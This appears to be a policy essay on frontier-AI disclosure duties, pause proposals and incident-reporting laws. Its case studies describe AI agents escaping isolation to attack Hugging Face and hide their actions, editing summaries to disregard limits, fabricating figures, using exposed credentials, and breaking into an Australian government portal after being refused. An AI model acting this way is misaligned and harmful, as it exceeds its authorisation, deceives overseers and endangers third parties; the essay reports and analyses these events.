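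In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a pause because researchers could learn almost nothing about dangerous agents from the models of the time. He later thought that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. As the next steps after embedded evaluators, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. If every company slowed down together, none would lose its commercial position.

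Rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law, so Amodei said the companies would need help from governments. He thought a worldwide pause was unlikely soon, because countries would struggle to check on one another and might cheat, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all expressed support. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the two dangers that worried Amodei most, since both can arise inside a company before any release.

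Governments were less welcoming. President Trump refused a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese response called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). China's *Global Times* newspaper saw it as an attempt to shut China out of AI governance. Amodei's plan included keeping American controls on exports to China, which probably made it less attractive there.

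Other critics distrusted those making the argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should set the pace, particularly when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown does tend to benefit whoever is ahead. Karnofsky had argued, in the company's favour, that the leader is the most credible one to offer a draw. Both can be right, in which case Anthropic is well placed to propose a slowdown but should not write its terms.

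In November, Amodei asked Congress for a law with five elements, including a waiting period before developers may use a powerful new model to help build the next one. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei hadn't said who would control the officials with power to stop AI development, and that large companies would end up writing the rules to keep others out (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). His objection is a good reason to limit those officials' powers and let companies appeal to a court, but it doesn't show that an unregulated race is safer. Representative Greg Casar thought the proposal too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

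### Pausing alone

Karnofsky predicted in February 2026 that no frontier company would "unilaterally pause or slow AI development (by a significant amount)" because of a policy like Anthropic's. Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work without waiting for their rivals.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run of that kind until August 28. In September, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that gave them tools. Anthropic announced in August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended some riskier kinds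 of training for several weeks.

Anthropic went further in November. It postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it was better at detecting misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work had not gone well enough by January. He called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

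So a company can stop by itself, at least for some weeks, and developers can no longer say that competition makes this impossible. Karnofsky's prediction may still be correct as worded, since it concerned significant pauses made because of a company's policy. No company has yet tried pausing for a year. It is also not known whether Anthropic will lose the lead because of its delay, or whether any rival will slow down in response.

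Competition still seems to limit how far a company will go alone. Anthropic waits 14 days before letting its new frontier models help with research on later ones, except on safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

Competition is also a much weaker excuse for some dangers than for others. If criminals can get a rival's model that is just as good at breaking into computers, a developer that withholds its own may protect hospitals only briefly. But if a developer's own agents are escaping its test environment and attacking other people's computers, stopping them ends that danger whatever its competitors do.

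## What developers must tell regulators and the public

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download, announced that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it. In the meantime, companies wondering whether they would be next needed information that only OpenAI could supply.

### Why knowledge creates a duty

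A developer usually knows more about its models than anyone else does. It runs the tests, keeps the logs, and sees the failures that it fixes before release. If it tells nobody, hospitals can't repair the weakness its model can exploit, and legislators can't make rules about an ability they have never heard of. The argument for a duty of candour has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who puts other people in serious danger owes them the information they need to protect themselves, unless giving it would do more harm than good.
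2. Developers sometimes learn that a model endangers people who can't find this out for themselves in time.
3. Those people, or the authorities that protect them, could use the information.
4. So the developer must give the information to whoever can use it.

The first premise is that creating a danger strengthens the duty to warn others about it. A hiker who notices a cracked bridge ought to warn others, but the duty is much stronger for the haulage company whose overloaded lorry cracked it. A developer that has trained a model able to break into hospital computer systems has likewise created a danger. It must warn others even if it had good reasons for training the model, just as the haulage company must even if its lorry was carrying medicine.

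The second premise is only sometimes true, because outsiders do find things out. METR tests models before release, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself. But evaluators depend on the access that developers give them, and victims notice an attack only once it has begun. Developers may also be getting less able to see what their own models are doing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model and found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour. Developers should disclose such declines too, or outsiders will keep trusting a kind of monitoring that no longer works as well.

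The third premise means the information has to reach someone who can use it well. If the developer publicly disclosed which hospital software has an unrepaired weakness, it would help criminals more than patients. Telling the firm that makes the software would help patients more.

### Answering, volunteering and giving access

If a regulator asks a developer whether its model can break into hospital systems, the developer may sometimes have a legal right not to answer, but it has no right to lie. It must also disclose dangerous capabilities that the regulator hasn't asked about, because a regulator that asks only about biological weapons would not otherwise learn of the risk to hospitals.

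Developers therefore also have to volunteer information that nobody has thought to ask for. This is harder because a company can't report everything its testers notice, so it needs to know which findings matter. The recent laws on frontier models address this by listing the documents and events that developers must report.

A developer can't report a danger it has missed. If its testers never discovered the break-in ability, a regulator could learn of it only by testing the model. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and to demand access to do so. California's and New York's laws on frontier models give state officials no such right. Access also has drawbacks, since every new connection to an unreleased model gives thieves another way to reach it, and a regulator without skilled testers would learn little.

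A developer can mislead lawmakers without saying anything false. If it tells a committee that its model passed every standard safety test, knowing that no standard test covers breaking into hospital computer systems, the committee will probably believe that those systems are safe from the model. The developer must also correct statements that have stopped being true. If it said in March that its models could not break into hospital systems, and finds in June that a new one can, it has to tell the committee. It may still oppose a bill, and it can honestly make a wrong prediction about what the bill would cost. Security is never a good excuse for misleading a legislature, because the developer can say that it will answer sensitive questions only in private.

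California's SB 53 makes part of this duty law. It forbids developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

### What to publish and what to report in confidence

Security researchers who find a flaw in software customarily tell the maker privately, then publish the details after the maker has fixed it or after a fixed period, often 90 days. This custom suits the hospital case. The developer could tell the software firm and the government's cybersecurity agency at once, and everyone else after the hospitals have installed the fix.

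The public needs enough information straight away to judge whether the developer and the regulator are doing their jobs. That includes which dangers the developer tests for, what it found in general terms, what conditions it sets for release, and whether the model met them. The regulator also needs details that would be dangerous or unfair to publish, such as how someone might steal the model's weights or which user's conversations led to an investigation.

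California requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new model. They must also send incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives them in confidence. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments of internal use public, according to a California Legislature analysis.

California may keep too much about AI incidents confidential. The public can't obtain incident reports under the state's public-records law, and California does not require developers to publish them after the danger has passed. From January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so officials may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep them anonymous. If a developer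 failed to file a required report, few people outside the government would be able to tell.

Secrecy is easiest to justify while a weakness is unrepaired or an investigation is under way. After that, the developer should have to publish an account of the incident, omitting only details that are still dangerous. The office that will administer New York's law could impose such a rule, because it is allowed to require developers to publish more about safety, including after an incident.

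### Four sets of rules

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach of the four. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes a model has such risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out how a developer can comply. OpenAI has signed the code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

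The three American state laws start at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times as many, and reserve most of their duties for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York copied much of it in amendments to its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (New York State Assembly, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). Governor J. B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

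| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup>, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
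| What they publish | A summary of training data and, where needed to reduce risk, summaries of the safety framework and model reports | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | As in California | As in California, plus the results of audits |
| What they send to officials | Safety framework, model reports and serious incidents | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | As in California | As in California |
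| Which officials | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency; incidents also go to the attorney general |
| Deadline for incidents | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one has occurred |
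| If death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| In effect | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, with four parts:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
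- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

By this definition, the test result in the hospital case is not an incident, because the model has not hurt anybody, deceived the developer or escaped. If the developer judged that the ability created a catastrophic risk, it would have to summarise that assessment in its public report on the model. That report isn't due until the day of release, when criminals could also start using the model. If the developer's own staff were already using the model, it would also have to summarise the internal risks for the state, normally every three months, but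 nobody would have to tell the hospitals in either case.

The threshold for catastrophic risk leaves out smaller dangers too. The risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that could shut down a single clinic and kill ten people would fall below that threshold. A hacking risk also counts only if the model would act without meaningful human oversight, or would escape the control of its developer or user, so the definition might not cover a disaster caused by a criminal who directed every step himself.

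A bill in Congress would deal with the hospital case better. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. Commerce would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones. A report on the break-in ability could reach the government months before release. The Commerce Department would determine the bill's scope by choosing the models and the thresholds.

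### Making a company follow its own rules

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the weights, and how it handles risks from its own use of the model. The legislature let the company set its own safety limits but made it unlawful to ignore them.

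Suppose the company whose framework sets a limit of 20% on simulated hospital break-ins releases the model that succeeded in 35%. The statute makes this broken promise a violation of the law, and officials don't have to prove that 20% was the right limit or that anyone was hurt. New York explicitly lists a developer's failure to comply with its own framework among the violations for which the state's attorney general can sue.

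Legislatures know less than developers about where the limits should be, and a limit that made sense for one model may make no sense for the next. Developers can also revise their own frameworks faster than legislatures can amend statutes. Companies have adopted some statutory language in these frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, almost the same figures as the state laws use.

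The company can avoid its limit by rewriting its framework. If it first raised the limit to 40%, it could release the same model at once, and would then have 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons. This gap would close if a rule made changes to a limit take effect only after publication, and never for a model that has already failed the old limit.

Companies have a reason to write vaguely, since a framework that promises only "appropriate" safeguards is hard to violate. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each subject, while New York requires slightly more, a description "in detail" of how they "handle" it. Officials could use New York's wording to reject an empty framework, but it gives them no numerical standard to require instead.

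### The attack on Hugging Face, day by day

The attack began during an evaluation of the hacking skills of OpenAI's agents. A brief independent investigation that METR published in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked rather than steal the answers. The agent also tried to hide its actions, according to *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (The Korea Times, 2026).

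OpenAI's own technical report on the incident, also from August, gives 20 July as the day it concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Counting from that day, the deadlines fall as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them |
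| 23 July | The 72 hours in New York's and Illinois's laws would have run out, had those laws been in effect |
| 25 July | The EU code's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach run out |
| 4 August | California's 15 days run out |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, publish reports |

OpenAI publicly admitted its agents' role in July, before California's deadline. However, a public statement is not a report to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps such reports confidential.

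California's law was the only one of the three state laws in effect, and it is doubtful whether it required a report. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage to Hugging Face was nowhere near $1 billion, so the incident could only qualify under the part of the definition about deceiving the developer. That part has an exception for tests designed to bring out such deception, but this test was designed to measure hacking, so OpenAI could not rely on the exception just because the agents' behaviour took place inside an evaluation. OpenAI would also struggle to deny that the attack showed increased catastrophic risk, because it has described the incident as a "warning shot" and as evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed.

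Whether the agents deceived OpenAI is harder to decide. An agent that uses an unguarded channel has escaped a control but hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. California's law probably required a report by 4 August if the agents also disguised their messages or altered records so that OpenAI's staff would not notice, but probably not if they hid only from Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, took the narrower view of a set of OpenAI incidents in September, telling Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

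Europe's rules fit the attack better. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and expressly includes cyberattacks, so it would be hard to argue that it excludes a break-in by 700 agents. The Act is less clear, because it defines a serious incident by harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. OpenAI might also argue that a model it was still testing was not yet on the European market. By signing the code, OpenAI may therefore have accepted a clearer duty to report than the Act alone imposes.

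The laws of New York and Illinois would have left the same doubt about deception, but given OpenAI much less time to report. Their 72-hour deadlines can start running when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred, so OpenAI's finding that its agents were "likely" responsible would have been enough to start them. In California, a developer might argue that it had not "discovered" the incident until it was certain. None of these laws clearly starts the deadline when a careful company would have noticed the incident, so a developer that is slow to read its logs gets more time to report than one that reads them daily.

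A better definition would include dangerous events that happened to cause no harm. American aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of a fire in flight, even if the plane lands safely. A similar rule for developers could require a report whenever a model enters someone else's computer system without permission. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident without any need to argue about whether it involved deception or catastrophic risk.

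### OpenAI's disclosure framework

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials had known and decided not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The EU code was little help, since The Next Web found that a wiki full of agents' messages did not fit well into either of the code's categories, security breaches and serious harm. OpenAI then wrote on X that it was "past time for us to define standards" for disclosing such incidents, Gizmodo reported.

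OpenAI's reason for staying silent was poor. If a kind of misbehaviour recurs after a company has reported it, the recurrence is new information, because it suggests that the company has not fixed the problem.

OpenAI published its standards on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then investigate it and decide whether to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the teams put each case on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. It has set no timetable for complex cases, such as those where it may have to notify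 another company.

OpenAI released six reports along with the framework. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* gives a summary of each:

- An unreleased model changed the summaries it used to continue its own work, so as to disregard its normal limits. OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries to cover up mistakes or misaligned behaviour.
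- A model asked to find earnings figures searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.
- A model that had worked out an answer about the sizes of lakes uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source.
- Models used a software repository as a message board.
- Agents told to work only with local files shared them through a public website.

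Most of these cases fall far below the thresholds in the state laws, so OpenAI is disclosing more than American law requires. It also plans to publish some reports before it has solved the problems they describe, which gives other developers a chance to look for the same behaviour in their own models. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", and that it had often waited until it had several cases to report together. The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the uploads to October 2025, eleven months before the public heard of it.

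The framework is weakest in the cases where candour matters most. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have been on the slowest track, so even under the new rules the company would have had no deadline for publishing anything about it. OpenAI's staff also decide which cases to disclose, although the company has often had the most to lose from disclosure. It acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after outsiders had reported it. OpenAI was honest in warning that the six reports don't show how often misalignment happens, but a regulator needs to know that, and can't work it out from twenty-seven edited summaries without knowing whether they came from a hundred tasks or ten million.

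OpenAI has said what it "aims" to do but has not promised to do it. It could make the deadlines binding by writing them into the safety framework that California law requires it to follow. It also says that it wants to agree on more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators, and that it is working on ways to report such incidents to the American government.

### The dispute in Washington

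No federal statute yet requires developers to report on frontier models in this way. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 relies on their cooperation. It directs agencies to set up a framework in which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, notes that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. A developer with an embarrassing test result can therefore keep the model away from government testers.

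The American AI Security Act, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency a covered model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The agency would have 30 days to check the model for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without doing so if the government missed the deadline.

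Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about reviews that require secret intelligence on weapons. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it would have mixed motives when reviewing a model that had found a weakness in hospital software abroad. A review before release would also have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents when they attacked.

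The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If a developer's work created "an imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

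Anthropic's draft bill is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to the executive order. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger of a kind the bill lists. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model would foreseeably endanger people or property soon. The possible harm would have to meet the state laws' threshold for a catastrophic risk and result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

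There is a good deal of agreement that developers should have to report serious incidents. The harder questions are who may stop a model and whether a federal law should replace state laws. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though the company has said it will revise those parts. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is reworking it to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

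Trahan's approach to the states is better. Developers can fairly complain about having to file different reports in fifty states, but a single national form would fix that without lowering the standard. Her party will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump can still veto what it passes, so New York's and Illinois's laws will probably take effect before any federal law does.

### Four objections to disclosure

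A collection of reports on dangerous abilities would be worth stealing. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to three states and the EU, which would give spies four possible targets. This is a good argument for short reports, strict limits on who may read them, and one secure federal channel. All three state laws already allow for such a channel, since each lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, although New York would still require a copy. But regulators can't warn others about dangers they haven't been told about, and a developer's own records may be just as attractive to thieves.

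Developers also worry about trade secrets. The state laws let them remove trade secrets and details that would threaten security from what they publish, if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must keep the full text for five years. Most warnings need not reveal much, because saying that a model can break into hospital software doesn't show a rival how to train one. The greater danger is that a company will call an embarrassing fact a trade secret. Since the company first decides what to remove, someone independent should be able to read the full version.

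American developers could challenge disclosure rules under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. But in 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws. One required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. The other made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and the court objected even though the state would have kept those assessments confidential.

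A report that agents broke into a company's systems on 11 July states a plain fact, much like the reports drug makers must file within 15 days of learning of certain serious side effects. Estimating the chance that a model will contribute to mass death takes much more judgement, so the part of the laws covering such estimates is easier to challenge. The best defence is that both kinds of disclosure concern physical danger from a product, not which opinions people should see online. SB 53 also lets developers use their own methods and thresholds, so it doesn't force them to endorse the state's view of the risk.

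Finally, some people suspect that large developers are writing the rules for their own benefit. Expensive reporting requirements could protect a company with billions in revenue from new rivals that can't afford to comply. The $500 million threshold in the state laws mostly addresses this concern by exempting small companies from the heaviest duties. There is more reason to fear that large developers will make the rules too weak. Moran's bill would have the Commerce Department consult developers about what they must report, and Anthropic's draft would set a high bar for blocking a model. Lawmakers have to ask developers for facts that nobody else has, but they should be more cautious about letting developers decide what counts as an incident, since OpenAI judged that the German wiki did not.

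## What developers owe foreign governments and people abroad

Under the three American state laws, developers must report some incidents to state officials, but they don't have to warn anyone abroad. An AI agent can reach a computer in Nairobi or Canberra about as easily as one in California, so these laws leave out many of the people it could hurt.

Suppose a company runs a rifle range beside a border, and a village lies on the other side, behind the targets. The company has to put up a wall that stops stray bullets. It could not defend a lower wall by pointing out that the villagers are foreigners. The argument about developers is similar:

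1. A developer must not endanger hospital patients at home, because they have an interest in staying alive and haven't agreed to the risk.
2. Patients abroad have the same interest and haven't agreed to the risk either.
3. The developer can foresee and prevent the danger to patients abroad about as well as the danger to patients at home.
4. So the developer has the same duty to patients abroad.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt, because a developer in San Francisco may not know what software a Kenyan hospital uses. But it probably knows just as little about a hospital in Ohio, and some of the most important precautions, such as cutting a test environment off from the internet, protect both hospitals.

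Some philosophers think that people owe more to their fellow citizens than to foreigners. Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that duties to reduce economic inequality hold only among people who live under the same state, but he thought that everyone must respect the basic rights of people everywhere. Under his view, an American developer might have no duty to share its profits with Kenyans, but it would still have a duty not to endanger them.

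### What a government can demand

A foreign government owns computers, makes laws and protects its people, and in each role it can have a complaint against a developer.

If an agent breaks into a ministry's computers, the ministry is a victim with the same complaint as Hugging Face. It can demand a full account of what the agent did, help with repairs, and payment for its losses. If nobody else was at risk, it can also drop the matter.

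A government decides what people may do to computers on its territory. Having no office there doesn't excuse a developer from those laws, just as never having visited a country doesn't excuse a swindler who cheats people there by telephone. This duty has limits, and a developer ought to refuse if a government orders it to identify dissidents from their chats. But a law against breaking into computers is nothing like that order. Ministers who negotiate with a developer also need honest information from it.

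A government needs warnings early enough to act on them because it is responsible for protecting its people. Its claim to these warnings rests on the people's own claims, so it can't waive that claim for them. If a health ministry would suppress a warning, or use the weakness it describes against its own citizens, the developer should warn the hospitals directly.

A government may lose very little as a victim and still have a serious complaint about the warning, as Australia did in 2026.

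### The break-in at the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, had a website where researchers could look up Medicare statistics. In June 2026, as part of its internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI did not intend to release this model, and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products.

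Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. It dates the break-in to around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June. (It was still 18 June in the United States, the date many reports give.) The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The Medicare portal also rejected some of its requests, but the agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

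OpenAI later found that its models had been active on the websites of four Australian agencies. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) sets out the company's account:

| Agency | What OpenAI's models did | What OpenAI says they did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server | Records of individual patients or clients |
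| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Used a public crime map to obtain settings, logs and information about the website | Crime records of individuals |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to obtain settings and aggregate survey results | Medical records or identifiable survey answers |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Collected statistics that seem to have been public, and tried without success to get around access controls | Medical records |

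The direct harm was small. Albanese called it minor, and the information taken from the Medicare portal has since become public. But an agent that can run commands on a server and collect credentials such as passwords and access keys could do far more damage on a server that held patients' records.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said on 24 September that the models' interactions with the other three agencies appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI's account, published five days later, was less reassuring. An agency would want to know about an attempt to get into its systems even if the attempt failed and nothing was taken.

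OpenAI said it sets such tasks to make its models better at finding and analysing public information. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it had trouble finding them and did things nobody had authorised. This account is believable, and a company that didn't intend a break-in is less to blame than one that did. But OpenAI chose to run a model with reduced safeguards on the live internet. It has since blocked live access in these research environments and has its models work from stored copies of web pages, which it could presumably have done before June.

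### How the warning reached Canberra

The warning took a long time to arrive. In Australian time, the main events were these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs |
| Early September | Sam Altman meets Marles and does not mention it |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
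| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the national cybersecurity centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it |
| 24 September | Albanese makes it public |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises |

The prime minister's office learned of the server break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI didn't notice the break-in for up to 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling anyone in Australia. Once the Australian government had been told, the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

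OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the agent and alerted staff at once, which would have removed most of the first delay. The 29 days are much harder to excuse, because the weakness was still there and a criminal who found it could have run commands on a government server, as the agent had.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's explanation to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify the authorities. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard, and that society's representatives should decide more "so we are not making all these decisions".

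He was right that a law should settle deadlines and procedures. But a company that knows its agent has broken into someone's server doesn't need a reporting standard to tell the owner. OpenAI may have had no legal duty to warn Australia, but it had a moral one, because its model had found the vulnerability and nobody in the Australian government knew about it.

Kwon also said that Altman didn't know about the break-in when he met Marles. If so, Altman did not mislead him. But the company had the information while its chief executive was discussing cooperation with a minister who didn't have it. Before a company sends its chief executive to meet a foreign government, it should check whether there is anything it needs to disclose to that government.

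The email contained a mistake. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of 29 September listed credentials among the things the model had taken. People who believe their passwords are safe have less reason to change them. Unless OpenAI corrected the mistake privately, Services Australia had the wrong information for 19 days. Warnings sent within a day or two often contain errors, which most people would forgive, but OpenAI had taken a month to send this one.

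Australia was responsible for some of the delay. Staff took almost 36 hours to find the email, and the agency did not confirm the weakness until after the weekend. Governments that want prompt warnings should publish a phone number that someone answers at night. Even without such a number, OpenAI could have phoned the national cybersecurity centre instead of writing to a mailbox that security researchers use for tips.

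Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised the affected agencies technical support, offered to help strengthen Australia's cyber defences, and said it would set up an Australian task force with independent experts. OpenAI owed the agencies the technical support. It should also pay for the forensic investigation, which Australia would not have needed without the unauthorized access. The wider help may be useful, but it doesn't replace what OpenAI owes. It also gives OpenAI a part in designing Australia's response to a mistake the company made, so the government should get its main advice elsewhere.

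### The response of November 2026

Albanese ordered a rapid review in September, and on 10 November his government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The government has not published the full review, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes several of the recommendations. Some are cautious, such as the one that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Accepting that recommendation does not commit the government to making reporting mandatory.

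Albanese went further in his announcement, saying that companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the rules would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would also have to keep security controls in place at every stage of development. The agent in June was running an internal model, so a law covering only released products would not have applied to it. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

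The most unusual proposal is a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose employees or agents bribe foreign officials.

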